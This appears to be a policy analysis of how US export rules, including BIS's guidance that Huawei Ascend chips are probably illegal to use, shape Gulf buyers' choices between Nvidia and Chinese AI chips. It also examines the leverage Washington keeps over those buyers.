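The remaining possibility is that a Chinese cloud in Riyadh would use Chinese chips, either Huawei's or Alibaba's own. These would be as scarce for it as for any other foreign user, and using them would raise the same legal problem that a Gulf buyer of Ascends would face.

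Customers hardly need accelerators for ordinary cloud services such as storage, websites and databases, so Chinese clouds can grow in the Gulf for years without providing an alternative to Nvidia's chips.

### Why BIS considers Ascend chips illegal to use

The legal warning is in BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (13 May 2025). General Prohibition 10, a long-standing part of the export regulations, forbids anyone to buy, use, finance, store, transport or service a US-controlled item if they know that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it.

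BIS's reasoning starts with the same kind of foreign direct product rule that covers Korean chips. Huawei and its foundry probably also relied on US software and equipment, which would put their chips under US jurisdiction even if the chips never left China.

To have the chips made, Huawei's chip designers had to send design files to the foundry, and the foundry had to send the finished chips back. BIS considers it highly probable that each transfer needed a US licence. Another licence may also have been needed because companies on the Entity List took part. Unless BIS granted the required licences, the chip is the product of an export violation.

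The last step is whether the buyer knew of a violation, and awareness of a high probability is enough. Because the guidance publicly states that a violation is likely, a Saudi agency that bought Ascend chips could hardly plead ignorance. It could protect itself by getting Huawei to confirm that BIS had authorised the transfers, but Huawei almost certainly can't do that.

The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It doesn't name the 950 series, which Huawei hadn't announced yet, but BIS says the list isn't exhaustive. What matters is whether a Chinese chip exceeds the performance thresholds. The 950DT performs 486 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

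486 × 16 = 7,776 TPP

Huawei's newest chip is well above the 4,800 limit, so the same presumption applies to it as to Huawei's older chips. The warning also covers sufficiently powerful chips from every other Chinese designer, including Cambricon and Alibaba.

The only exemption is for technical analysis of an individual chip, for example by destroying it to see how it works. Under it, a Gulf university could take a 950DT apart, but not run a pilot chatbot on a thousand of them. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* concludes that the guidance amounts to a ban for Americans and foreigners alike. It adds that the usual licence exceptions for chips don't help, because General Prohibition 10 requires a separate waiver.

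### How firm the legal ground is

BIS has used this method before. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025), by a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, traces it to the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Until then, according to Lichtenbaum, General Prohibition 10 had mattered mainly after a company reported its own violation and wanted to keep dealing with the goods. In 2022 BIS began publishing lists of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia or Belarus in breach of US rules. After that, anyone who refuelled or repaired a listed aircraft could be said to know about the violation.

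BIS identified particular planes and flights when it acted on aircraft, but for chips it presumes a violation for a whole class of products and leaves the buyer to prove otherwise. That presumption has a weaker factual basis, although it's hard to see how Huawei could have made these chips without breaking US rules.

BIS's authority is less certain over companies that are less directly involved with the chip. Its officials have told industry groups that supplying a part for someone else's Ascend server, or updating software that supports the chip, would be a violation. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear, since the part's supplier arguably isn't using or servicing the chip.

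Even so, the broad reading would cause trouble in a Gulf data centre. An operator that ran Ascends beside its Nvidia machines would probably want American storage, network equipment and security software for both. The suppliers might refuse to support the Ascends, because a small contract in Riyadh wouldn't be worth a dispute with BIS.

It's also unclear what the guidance means for customers who rent computing power. BIS's old opinions on rented computing may not protect them, because General Prohibition 10 forbids using the item, and a customer who runs a model on a chip in Shantou is in some sense using that chip. BIS could probably make that argument against a company that rented a whole cluster, but it would be absurd to apply it to everyone who sends a question to a Chinese chatbot.

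### The change of wording

BIS softened its public statement about Ascend chips soon after issuing it. The original press release said that using them "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. The current version, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), mentions only "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips. The Japan Times reported that Beijing had accused Washington of undermining the trade talks the two governments had just held in Geneva.

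The change made little legal difference. Under the guidance, companies "in the United States and abroad" still risk fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. But the change showed that the White House might hold back on enforcement to protect a trade deal with China. A Gulf government could reasonably guess that the warning would be enforced more strictly in some months than in others.

China's commerce ministry has also warned of legal consequences for "any organization or individual" that helps to implement the US measures, Fortune reported in May 2025. A Gulf company that cancelled a Huawei contract and cited the BIS guidance could in theory face penalties in China. This wouldn't worry G42 much, but it might worry Saudi Aramco, which sells a great deal of oil to China and owns parts of refineries there. Gulf companies that don't want Huawei's chips therefore have good reason to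 decline them without publicly citing the US guidance.

### How G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers

G42 has already had to choose between American and Chinese technology. It had extensive links with China, including Huawei equipment in its data centres and a fund that invested in Chinese companies such as ByteDance. In late 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 couldn't work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. In January 2024 the chairman of a US congressional committee asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List. By February G42's fund had sold its Chinese holdings.

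Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies backed the deal with a security agreement they had developed with the US and UAE governments.

G42 did break with China, but Abu Dhabi's break was less complete, because Lunate, another investment firm in the emirate, reportedly took over management of the fund with the Chinese holdings. Washington seems to have cared most about keeping Chinese technology and influence away from the company that would receive American chips.

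G42 waited 19 months after the Microsoft deal for its own authorisation for up to 35,000 GB300s, which came in November 2025. theCUBE Research oversimplifies when it attributes the UAE's upgrade in July 2026 directly to the removal of Huawei hardware, since BIS gave several other reasons. But G42 would almost certainly not be on the UAE's list of approved buyers if it still ran Huawei equipment.

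Returning to Huawei would now put G42's approved status at serious risk. That status comes up for renewal in April 2027, and buying even a few hundred Ascend chips before then would give BIS an easy reason to refuse.

### What Saudi buyers have promised

Humain has made a similar choice, though it had less to undo. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said the company won't buy Huawei equipment. The Commerce Department's November 2025 authorisation also came with security and reporting conditions, so Humain would have trouble hiding an Ascend cluster if it built one.

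Alat, another Saudi state company, went further. In May 2024 the head of the $100 billion technology and manufacturing fund said it would divest from China if the United States asked. He said Washington had so far asked only for Chinese and American supply chains to be kept apart.

A promise by Humain doesn't bind SDAIA, Aramco or a Saudi university. An executive's public remark is also easier to go back on than a licence condition, which BIS can enforce by refusing the next shipment.

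US licence conditions can make it hard to run US and Chinese chips at the same site. theCUBE Research notes that US licences for Microsoft's sites in the UAE have restricted who may work there. One licence, from late 2024, reportedly required Microsoft to bar anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China. A Gulf buyer of Huawei's Ascend chips would probably need Huawei engineers on site for months, so under a similar condition it would have to put those chips in a separate building with separate staff.

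### Would Washington tolerate a small Chinese purchase?

The United States tolerates a lot of Chinese technology in the Gulf. Lee's employer, the broadcaster MBN, has counted dozens of agreements since 2018 between Chinese technology companies and partners in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. They include agreements with Huawei on Arabic text and speech, and with Baidu on cloud services and self-driving cars. The largest with a published value is a $206 million joint venture with SenseTime, a facial recognition company, from 2022. By comparison, installing 35,000 GB300s would cost around $2.7 billion at Epoch AI's price for Stargate UAE.

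Some of these partners share an owner with companies that receive American chips. Alibaba's Saudi cloud is a joint venture with STC, a telecom company majority-owned by the Public Investment Fund, which also owns Humain. The Commerce Department still approved Humain's chips. Saudi officials are also open about their interest in China. *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (Warner, 2026) quotes a senior official at the September conference praising a "great wave" of Chinese innovation. A month later, Humain announced its latest Nvidia expansion.

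Washington has been stricter about Huawei when it thought US technology was at risk. The UAE agreed in January 2021 to buy 50 American F-35 fighters, but US officials wanted it to remove Huawei equipment from its mobile networks first. The UAE suspended the talks that December and kept Huawei. It still got advanced AI chips later, so the dispute over mobile networks didn't block its access to other US technology.

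An Ascend purchase would be a harder case than any of these because Ascend chips compete with Nvidia's, while mobile networks and ordinary clouds don't. General Prohibition 10 also has no exception for small quantities, and US officials have said that size isn't their main concern. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the US "shouldn't take too much comfort" in China's low production, because Chinese companies have global ambitions.

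The risk depends mainly on who buys. If Humain bought 3,000 910Bs before receiving the 35,000 GB300s it had permission to import, it would gain the equivalent of 1,200 H100s and risk losing the equivalent of about 87,500.

1,200 ÷ 87,500 = 1.4%

So if the purchase raised the chance of losing the approval by more than 1.4 percentage points, Humain could expect to end up with less computing power. The real threshold is lower, because Humain also needs approval for hundreds of thousands of future chips. BIS can't easily take back American chips once they are installed, but it can refuse to approve the next batch. This calculation leaves out any bargaining value a Huawei purchase might have.

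SDAIA's position is different because it doesn't depend on a large American order of its own. BIS could punish the agency by putting it on the Entity List, but that would be an extreme way to treat a partner government over a few thousand weak chips. Private pressure seems more likely. If SDAIA bought a small cluster, kept it in its own building and used it only for Saudi government services, US officials might well complain but take no further action. No Gulf government has tested this, and the officials who approve Humain's licences could still hold SDAIA's purchase against the whole country.

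### Why there have been so few deals

The chip shortage explains why Huawei's offers were small, but not why the Emiratis turned down the chips Huawei did have.

Chip quality better explains that refusal. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100. Huawei was offering the Gulf the 910B, which has half as many dies as the 910C. Capacity's *Huawei AI chip gains orders from ByteDance and Alibaba* (2026) notes that private companies in China were also slow to adopt the earlier Ascends, even though they had fewer alternatives and no American licences to protect. Foreign interest seems to have grown as the product improved. Egypt and Malaysia were both considering Huawei in 2026, and Egypt would have received the company's latest chip.

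Malaysia's retreat in May 2025 is the clearest single piece of evidence for the role of US pressure. Neither the chips nor Huawei's ability to supply them changed in the few days between the announcement and the denial. The new factor was attention from Washington, which had just declared the chips probably illegal. The evidence from Egypt is more mixed. The State Department lobbied against Huawei's bid, but Egypt also got an attractive Nvidia project and may simply have preferred it.

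Gulf buyers were still waiting for most of the American chips they wanted when Huawei approached them in mid-2025. The Commerce Department hadn't approved shipments for any of the large deals from President Trump's visit in May. If Humain and G42 had been desperate for computing power, that was the time to buy from Huawei. They waited instead, presumably because they expected Washington to approve the shipments and knew that ordering from Huawei might change its decision.

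The main reason G42 and Humain didn't buy from Huawei was therefore probably that they expected to get American chips. That expectation also gave US pressure much of its force. For SDAIA and other buyers with modest needs, the small supply and poor quality of Huawei's chips probably mattered more. Huawei's offer to Egypt suggests that the company could now send a ministry in Riyadh about 2,000 of its best chips within a year. But it has never publicly offered any country enough chips to replace those covered by one of the approvals that G42 and Humain won in November 2025.

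## How an alternative supplier changes US leverage

A Gulf buyer can bargain with Washington without being able to fully replace its American chips, and some US aims are easier to frustrate than others. For example, a few thousand Huawei Ascend chips in a Saudi ministry would add almost nothing to the kingdom's computing power but would defeat a US effort to keep Huawei's chips out of the country.

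### A model of leverage

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) traces a powerful country's leverage to how much worse off its target would be if it rejected the demands and lost its supply than if it accepted them and kept it. For a Gulf chip buyer, that supply is US chips.

Leverage = value of US supply − value of the outside option

Outside option = substitute chips × relative performance − extra costs − US supply forfeited

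Both lines are measured in US chips of the kind the buyer wants. The extra costs are electricity, buildings and porting software, converted into the number of US chips the same money would buy. The forfeited supply is any other US chips the buyer loses by dealing with Huawei. The outside option can't fall below zero, because the buyer can always turn down the substitutes and go without.

Suppose Humain wants 100,000 US chips and Washington refuses. Huawei can deliver 10,000 chips, each a quarter as powerful.

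10,000 × 0.25 = 2,500

The refusal leaves Humain with 2.5% of the computing power it wanted, before it pays for any porting, so it would concede a lot to get the decision reversed.

Now suppose Huawei can deliver 200,000 chips, each half as powerful.

200,000 × 0.5 = 100,000

Humain gets all the computing power it wanted, but it has to house, power and program twice as many chips. If that costs as much as 20,000 US chips, US leverage is worth 20,000 chips, compared with at least 97,500 in the first case. (The earlier cost comparison with GB300s put Huawei's disadvantage at 14% or more.)

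### Where refusal stops removing computing power

The table shows how much of a 100,000-chip order the substitutes would replace, before extra costs and forfeited supply.

| Substitute chips | A tenth as powerful | A quarter as powerful | Half as powerful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 50,000 | 5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 200,000 | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 400,000 | 40% | 100% | 100%, with as much again to spare |

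Until a buyer can replace every US chip, a US refusal to sell leaves it with less computing power. After that, a refusal only makes computing more expensive. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar distinction for materials such as gallium, which are such a small part of a product's cost that the main danger is losing them altogether, not paying more for them. Accelerators are a large part of a data centre's cost, so Washington keeps some leverage even over a buyer that can replace every chip, though one backed by a sovereign fund may be willing to pay the higher price.

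The number of chips matters more than their quality. In the first case, Humain would get 5% of its order if Huawei's chips were twice as good, but 50% if Huawei had twenty times as many. The number is also harder to predict. A 950DT has about a fifth of a GB300's arithmetic speed and half its memory speed, while China might spare anything from no chips to the equivalent of 44,000 H100s in 2026. Even if one buyer received that maximum, which equals about 17,600 GB300s, it would get only 18% of a 100,000-chip order.

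If the buyer still expects American chips, losing them can outweigh both. Buying 3,000 910Bs would have been a mistake for Humain if it raised the chance of losing its approval for American chips by more than 1.4 percentage points. That limit is 2.5 points in the first case here and 80 points in the second, where Humain gains 80,000 chips' worth of computing after costs.

This deterrent disappears if the United States permanently denies a buyer all American chips, because the buyer then has no American supply left to lose. Such a denial immediately makes Huawei's chips more attractive, even though they haven't improved. Washington discourages purchases of Chinese chips most effectively when it approves some American chips and keeps the buyer hoping for more.

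The table treats every chip as equally valuable, but a government would use its first thousand chips for its most urgent work. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) gives a formula that accounts for this difference in value when a supplier cuts off a whole country.

Loss = β ÷ (σ − 1) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − Ω))

Ω is the share of the country's spending that goes to the goods it loses, σ is how easily it can replace one input with another, and β is how much its output grows when it uses more of all inputs. Raising σ from 3 to 5 halves the loss. Lowering Ω from 95% to 85% reduces the loss by 37%, so a small amount of initial diversification helps disproportionately.

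If computing worked the same way, a modest Chinese supply would weaken US leverage by more than the table suggests. But the formula assumes that the country can buy as much of the alternative as it wants at the market price, and nobody can buy Ascend chips that way. The formula also fits a ministry better than a company like Humain, which earns roughly the same rent from its last chip as from its first.

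### How chips compare with other chokepoints

Much of the debate about this kind of power starts with *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), which argues that global networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can use it against others. The state can cut them off (the "chokepoint effect") or collect information about them (the "panopticon effect"). The paper's main examples are the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments.

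The AI chip supply chain also has hubs, where a few suppliers dominate the market. Akimitsu measures this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 when there is only one supplier. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174. Cloud computing scores 1,410 and the use of leading AI models about 1,150. A Saudi company can therefore choose among several clouds and models, but most of them depend on the same few suppliers of chipmaking equipment and parts.

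The comparison with SWIFT no longer holds once chips are delivered, because a data centre that loses access to Nvidia keeps the chips it has, while a bank that loses access to SWIFT can't send any more messages through it. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, the introduction to a book of replies to Farrell and Newman, Drezner (2020) warns against applying their idea to every kind of economic pressure. He adds that a country can escape dependence on one partner more easily than dependence on a network. Dependence on Nvidia has elements of both, since a buyer can switch to another supplier, but CUDA becomes more useful as more developers write for it, which makes switching harder.

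Drezner lists four conditions that make ordinary sanctions more likely to work: clear demands, cooperation from allies, no "black knight" willing to rescue the target, and little expectation of future conflict between the two sides. The United States largely meets the last three in the Gulf. The foreign direct product rule makes allies cooperate even if they object, and the only plausible black knight is short of chips. Gulf governments also expect to stay on good terms with Washington, so they have less reason to fear that conceding now will strengthen a future enemy. The US demands are less clear, especially the demand that G42 "become" a US company. The Middle East Institute has urged the Commerce Department to publish the security requirements it set for G42 and Humain.

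Washington can also weaken the alternative supplier. In *The Great Game* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger model two rival powers that both deal with third countries, so each power is those countries' alternative to the other. Selling chips to China earns the United States money, but it also helps China make AI products that third countries could use instead of American ones. The more easily those products can replace American ones, the more the United States gains by restricting chip sales to China.

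The 2024 restriction on selling memory to China shows how large this effect can be. SemiAnalysis's capacity estimate implies that, without the memory shortage, SMIC could supply enough processors for Ascends equivalent to about 3 million H100s a year. With the shortage, Epoch AI expects the equivalent of 880,000 in 2026. If China exported 5% in either case, the shortage would cut what a Gulf buyer could get from China from the equivalent of about 60,000 GB300s to 17,600. Restricting Korean memory sales to China may therefore give the US more leverage over Saudi Arabia than any condition in a Saudi export licence.

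### Four American aims

Refusing to sell chips, or attaching conditions to their sale, can be useful even when it falls well short of full success. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) recounts the political scientist David Baldwin's argument that full compliance almost never happens, so economic pressure should be judged against what the target would have done without it. That comparison gives different results for each of the four goals the United States might have for its chip controls in the Gulf.

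The simplest aim of US export controls is to deny a buyer computing power. In the first worked case, a US refusal removes 97.5% of what the buyer wanted, and in the second it removes none. A weak substitute barely matters if Washington wants to stop a country from running AI services for half the world, but it matters more if Washington wants to prevent one particular training run. Computing power equal to 2,500 GB300s, used at 30% of its rated speed, could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about two months. A government with a narrow purpose, such as a military or surveillance model, might not need more than that.

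Competition weakens security conditions less, because most of them are a small burden compared with the value of the chips. A buyer will accept a set of demands if together they hurt it less than losing US supply would. Suppose that for Humain, accepting guards, inspections and customer screening is as bad as losing 5,000 chips, turning away Chinese customers is as bad as losing 10,000, and giving up majority ownership is as bad as losing 30,000. In the first case, Humain would accept all three. In the second, losing US supply would leave it only 20,000 chips worse off, so it would accept the first two and reject the third. A good Chinese alternative would force Washington to choose among its demands well before it had to give up its security conditions.

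A weak substitute threatens the US aim of keeping Chinese equipment out more than any other US aim. That aim fails if anyone in the country buys Huawei's chips, and a buyer with small needs, such as a ministry, may be satisfied with 3,000 poor ones. US leverage over the ministry comes almost entirely from the American supply it would lose by buying from Huawei, which may be very little. Refusing it American chips would only push it towards Huawei.

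Even when a Saudi agency can buy chips from a non-US supplier, Washington can influence its choice by linking it to another Saudi buyer's export licence. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) traces a dominant country's power to its ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. For example, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could tell the Saudi government that a cluster of Huawei Ascend chips at SDAIA, the state data and AI authority, would slow approvals for Humain, the state-backed AI company. But the Saudi government would then count the loss of the SDAIA project, along with Washington's other demands, against buying US chips for Humain.

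The last aim is to prevent diversion, in which American chips or their computing power end up with Chinese companies. If Washington refuses to sell chips to Gulf buyers, they can't divert them, whatever Huawei can supply. An alternative supplier matters once Washington allows sales, because Washington then relies on the buyer to screen customers and report honestly, and the buyer's main reason to do so is that it wants more American chips. A Gulf company that could get its next 100,000 chips from Huawei would have less to lose from quietly renting its existing Nvidia machines to a Chinese developer.

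Some of this would correct itself. If China had enough Ascend chips to fill Gulf data centres, its own developers would have less need to rent there. They would probably still want Nvidia's chips for their quality, but less urgently, and they might pay less.

Selling chips with conditions also gives the US government information, as in Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. The November 2025 approvals require G42 and Humain to report to the Commerce Department, which can learn how they use the chips. It would get no such reports from a data centre that ran on Huawei's Ascend chips. Refusing to sell chips prevents those chips from being diverted, but it leaves the US government knowing less about who is using AI in the Gulf and for what.

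### What delay costs

A licence is worth less to the buyer if it arrives late, because the buyer is paying for an empty building while newer chips come out. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips has doubled about every 1.43 years. At that rate, a chip that would have been the fastest on sale if delivered on time is about 62% as fast as the best one if it arrives a year late. The Middle East Institute therefore wants the Commerce Department to set a standard time between approval and delivery.

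Washington can gain some leverage by delaying chip exports without formally refusing them, but only if the buyer can't get acceptable chips sooner from someone else. Suppose a buyer needs computing for five years, and taking Huawei's chips means giving up US supply throughout. If Huawei's chips aren't acceptable, US chips are the better choice even if they arrive four years and ten months late.

100,000 chips × 0.125 years = 2,500 chips × 5 years

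In the second case, Huawei's chips are worth 80,000 US chips after costs, so the buyer should wait no more than a year. This calculation leaves out the cost of idle buildings and of tenants who go elsewhere, both of which would shorten the time the buyer should wait. Even so, it helps explain why G42 and Humain waited through six months of silence in 2025 without ordering from Huawei.

### Whether refusals create the alternative

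Over time, using a chokepoint encourages other countries to build around it. Farrell and Newman write that when the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, China's government seems to have reconsidered its whole reliance on foreign chips. China itself withheld rare earths from Japan during a dispute in 2010, apparently with success, but Drezner notes that this weakened its ability to do so again in the long term.

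Even US allies build alternatives to technology that Washington controls, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) show with satellite navigation in *Sovereign by necessity?*. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

Chips are much harder to replace than satellites. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists factors that determine how long a chokepoint lasts, including the cost of switching, the time needed to qualify a new supplier, existing stocks and the time needed to build capacity. All four favour the United States for now. Huawei's stock of foreign memory is running out, and new Chinese memory production will probably not create a real surplus until the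 end of the decade. Drezner expects industries with very high fixed costs to be less vulnerable to disruption by a new technology.

A US refusal to sell chips to Gulf buyers would add little to China's incentive to expand production. Huawei already has more customers at home than it can supply, and US controls on China had already given Beijing enough reason to pay for new factories. The Gulf states can weaken US leverage more by preparing to switch, for example by training engineers on CANN, Huawei's software for its AI chips, choosing models that run on both US and Chinese chips, and building data centres with spare power. These steps would make Chinese chips more useful to the Gulf once they became available, though they would not increase the supply.

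*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, by Clayton and colleagues, concludes that a dominant country can preserve its power by committing to limits on how it uses that power. If buyers trust the limits, they have less reason to invest in alternatives. BIS arguably made such a commitment when it let approved companies in the UAE import chips without a licence. This commitment is weak, because G42's approval expires in April 2027 and BIS can change the list of approved companies. Saudi Arabia has had less reassurance than the UAE.

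### What remains after the chips arrive

Once 100,000 chips are running in Abu Dhabi, the United States can't repossess them or threaten to withhold them. Its remaining leverage is its control over the things the buyer will want next.

Access to new chip generations is the most valuable of these. If chip speeds keep doubling every 1.43 years, the best chips on sale three years from now will be more than four times as fast as today's. A company cut off now would still have working machines, but it would struggle to compete for customers who could rent newer ones elsewhere. The threat of a cutoff is therefore strong, but a cutoff would take a year or two to hurt, and the threat depends on Nvidia staying well ahead of Huawei.

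Withholding spare parts also works slowly. If 5% of a cluster's chips failed each year and the operator couldn't replace them, 86% would still work after three years. Failed switches and power equipment could take more chips offline, since each serves many chips, but a careful operator can store spares. Software already installed would generally keep running, but without Nvidia's updates it would be harder to run new models and fix security holes.

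Washington can cut off access to American models much faster. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. The dispute was about dangerous capabilities, not the Gulf, but it showed that Washington can stop a service within days. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate Stargate UAE, so the government could presumably pressure them as well as the owner of the chips.

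The more the Gulf relies on American tenants, the more leverage the US keeps after the chips are delivered. If OpenAI left, G42 could still run DeepSeek's free models on its GB300s, but it would have lost the customer that justified buying so many. The US has much less leverage over a Saudi ministry that runs an open model on its own Nvidia machines, because the service can continue without any American company's help.

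The November 2026 control on renting computing to Chinese companies also still applies after chips are delivered. But the penalty Morrison Foerster quotes for providing existing services without a licence is "future export restrictions", which deter only an operator that wants more US chips. A large supply of Chinese chips would therefore weaken the control on existing machines too.

The United States gave up some leverage in advance when it changed the UAE's status in July. BIS no longer decides on each shipment to an approved company, so it has fewer chances to ask for concessions. Hawkins (2026), in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*, reports that the Emirati government also gained licence-free access to sensitive technology for oil and gas production, which leaves Washington with fewer permissions it can threaten to withhold together. Leber, Phillips-Robins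 and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return.

Washington can still revoke the approvals, but that is harder than refusing them in the first place. It would mean publicly reversing a favour to a military partner, and the American companies building in Abu Dhabi would object. The expiry date for G42 and Core42 partly avoids this problem, because BIS can end their access by not renewing it.

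A government can also use its leverage for purposes that have little to do with chips or security. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX, whose licence applications BIS has promised to favour, invested $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for the Commerce Secretary to testify. The connection doesn't prove that the investment influenced the rule. But if a buyer can win favour by other means, outsiders can infer little about how much it has to concede from the fact that it could buy Chinese chips.

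### When a threat is believable

A buyer's threat to turn to Huawei gives it leverage only if Washington believes the buyer would carry it out. In the first worked case, Humain would not walk away from a US deal because it would be left with at most 2,500 chips. If accepting US conditions were equivalent to losing 5,000 chips, it would still have the equivalent of 95,000.

Humain's threat to walk away isn't automatically credible in the second case either, because walking away would leave it with 80,000 chips' worth of computing after costs, compared with 95,000 if it accepted. The threat becomes credible when US demands would take away more than 20,000 chips' worth of computing. A strong alternative therefore limits how much Washington can ask for, even if Humain never uses it.

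A threat to buy a few Huawei chips alongside American ones gives a buyer leverage because Washington wants to keep Huawei out, even though the chips would hardly change how much computing the buyer gets. SDAIA could make this threat more convincingly than Humain, because it has less US supply to lose. If the Saudi government coordinated the two, it could offer to cancel a small SDAIA project using Huawei's Ascend chips in return for faster approval of Humain's export licences. That would work only if US officials believed SDAIA really wanted the chips and didn't respond by delaying Humain's licences.

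The US threat also has to be believable. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) argues that the side that can more easily do without a trading relationship has power over the other. It estimates that a break in trade between Belarus and Russia would reduce economic activity by over a tenth in Belarus and by no more than 0.6% in Russia. Nvidia similarly depends less on Humain than Humain does on Nvidia. At Epoch AI's price for Stargate UAE, a data centre with 100,000 GB300s would cost about $8 billion, including the building. That is less than a tenth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one quarter, and Nvidia could probably sell the chips to someone else.

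Refusing to supply chips would hurt American companies more if they had already signed up as tenants in Gulf data centers. xAI would lose a planned site in Saudi Arabia, and OpenAI would lose capacity in Abu Dhabi that it might not find elsewhere for years. Gulf governments have good reason beyond the rent to want these tenants, because each is an American company that will lobby against a cut-off. Washington might still cut off supply to protect its reputation. Clayton and colleagues note in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* that a country that makes repeated threats gains credibility by carrying one out, since other targets are watching.

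Rivalry between the US and China can benefit a country that deals with both. In *The Great Game*, each power may improve its offer to build influence, which gives the country between them a better alternative to the other's offer. Egypt seems to have benefited somewhat in this way in 2026, when the State Department started looking for American suppliers after Huawei's bid. Saudi Arabia could try the same with a serious Huawei proposal for a government cluster. The proposal would have to be for chips that Huawei could deliver, because US officials can estimate Chinese production as well as anyone.

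## Does refusing the Gulf hand its market to China?

When the United States refuses to sell something, a rival supplier may fill the order. This is called backfill, and supporters of Gulf chip sales have warned about it since 2025. It happened with armed drones, which China could make in quantity, but not with AI chips, because Huawei has few to spare and the biggest Gulf buyers still expect to get American ones. Both of these conditions could change.

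### The argument for selling

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, gave the best-known version of this argument a week after President Trump's Gulf tour in May 2025. He said that rejecting the Gulf states would "drive them into the arms of China" and create a "Huawei Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, according to Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*. He added that the deals required Gulf countries to invest at least as much in the United States as at home, so America would also lose investment by refusing. In July, *'Do we have to alienate everybody?'* (Combs, 2025) reported that Sacks blamed the Biden administration's controls for burdening friendly countries such as the UAE.

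Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made the same argument about the world market. According to Wccftech, Sacks agreed with him that China would take over wherever American chips weren't available. Huang may be right, but he isn't neutral, because Nvidia profits from these sales.

Gulf governments can benefit from this argument without making it themselves. In *Imports and Influence*, Leber (2025) cites a study of Saudi foreign policy commentators, who didn't expect China to protect the kingdom but thought hinting at a turn to Beijing helped win American concessions. The study was about defence, but the same hint would be useful to a chip buyer.

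In the strongest version of this argument, Huawei can start winning customers without matching Nvidia today. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics argues in the Washington Examiner's *America’s sanctions are now China’s Huawei sales pitch* (2026) that the first installation only has to meet one customer's immediate needs. Local workers then learn the system, Huawei's software becomes established and maintenance contracts follow, all of which make the next sale easier. Huawei can use the revenue and customer feedback to improve the product. Stout says Huawei followed this strategy in telecoms, starting in markets that Western companies had overlooked.

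On this view, delay can do as much damage as refusal, and Stout wants faster and more predictable licensing. The Middle East Institute argues more mildly that clear American standards would encourage emerging markets to choose US technology over Chinese alternatives.

### Why Huawei couldn't fill the orders

The main reply is that China doesn't have enough chips to supply the Gulf. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Council on Foreign Relations study cited earlier, McGuire estimates that even on very generous assumptions, the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. If Huawei made a hundred times as many chips, it would still produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia.

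On Epoch AI's figures, the 35,000 GB300s approved for the UAE equal about a sixth of Huawei's 2025 production, so Huawei would need about two months of output to match one modest Gulf order. McGuire calculates that they equal half of that year's production, which looks too high.

ChinaTalk points out that each chip Huawei shipped to the UAE or Saudi Arabia would be one fewer in China. If Washington's main goal is to slow Chinese AI development, a large Huawei sale to Saudi Arabia would help achieve it.

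The shortage also weakens the claim that Gulf sales would make Huawei stronger. A Saudi order would mostly replace a Chinese one and add little revenue. Huawei's bid in Egypt covered about 0.13% of the chips that Epoch AI expects the company to make in 2026. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek already give Huawei far more feedback on its software than a Saudi ministry could. A Gulf customer would still give Huawei experience running its systems abroad and a success to show other governments, but those benefits are much smaller than what Sacks described.

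US officials disagreed about how to respond when Huawei offered a few thousand older chips to the Gulf in 2025. Some wanted to approve American sales quickly, before Huawei could lock in customers and return with larger shipments. Others, according to Advisor Perspectives, thought the small offers showed that the US could take its time and demand stronger security conditions. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* takes the second view, arguing that only the United States can supply high-end chips at scale.

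*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, also argues that Huawei can't replace Nvidia in the short term. But it says the real risk is how restricted countries adapt over the long run, which concerns Stout too.

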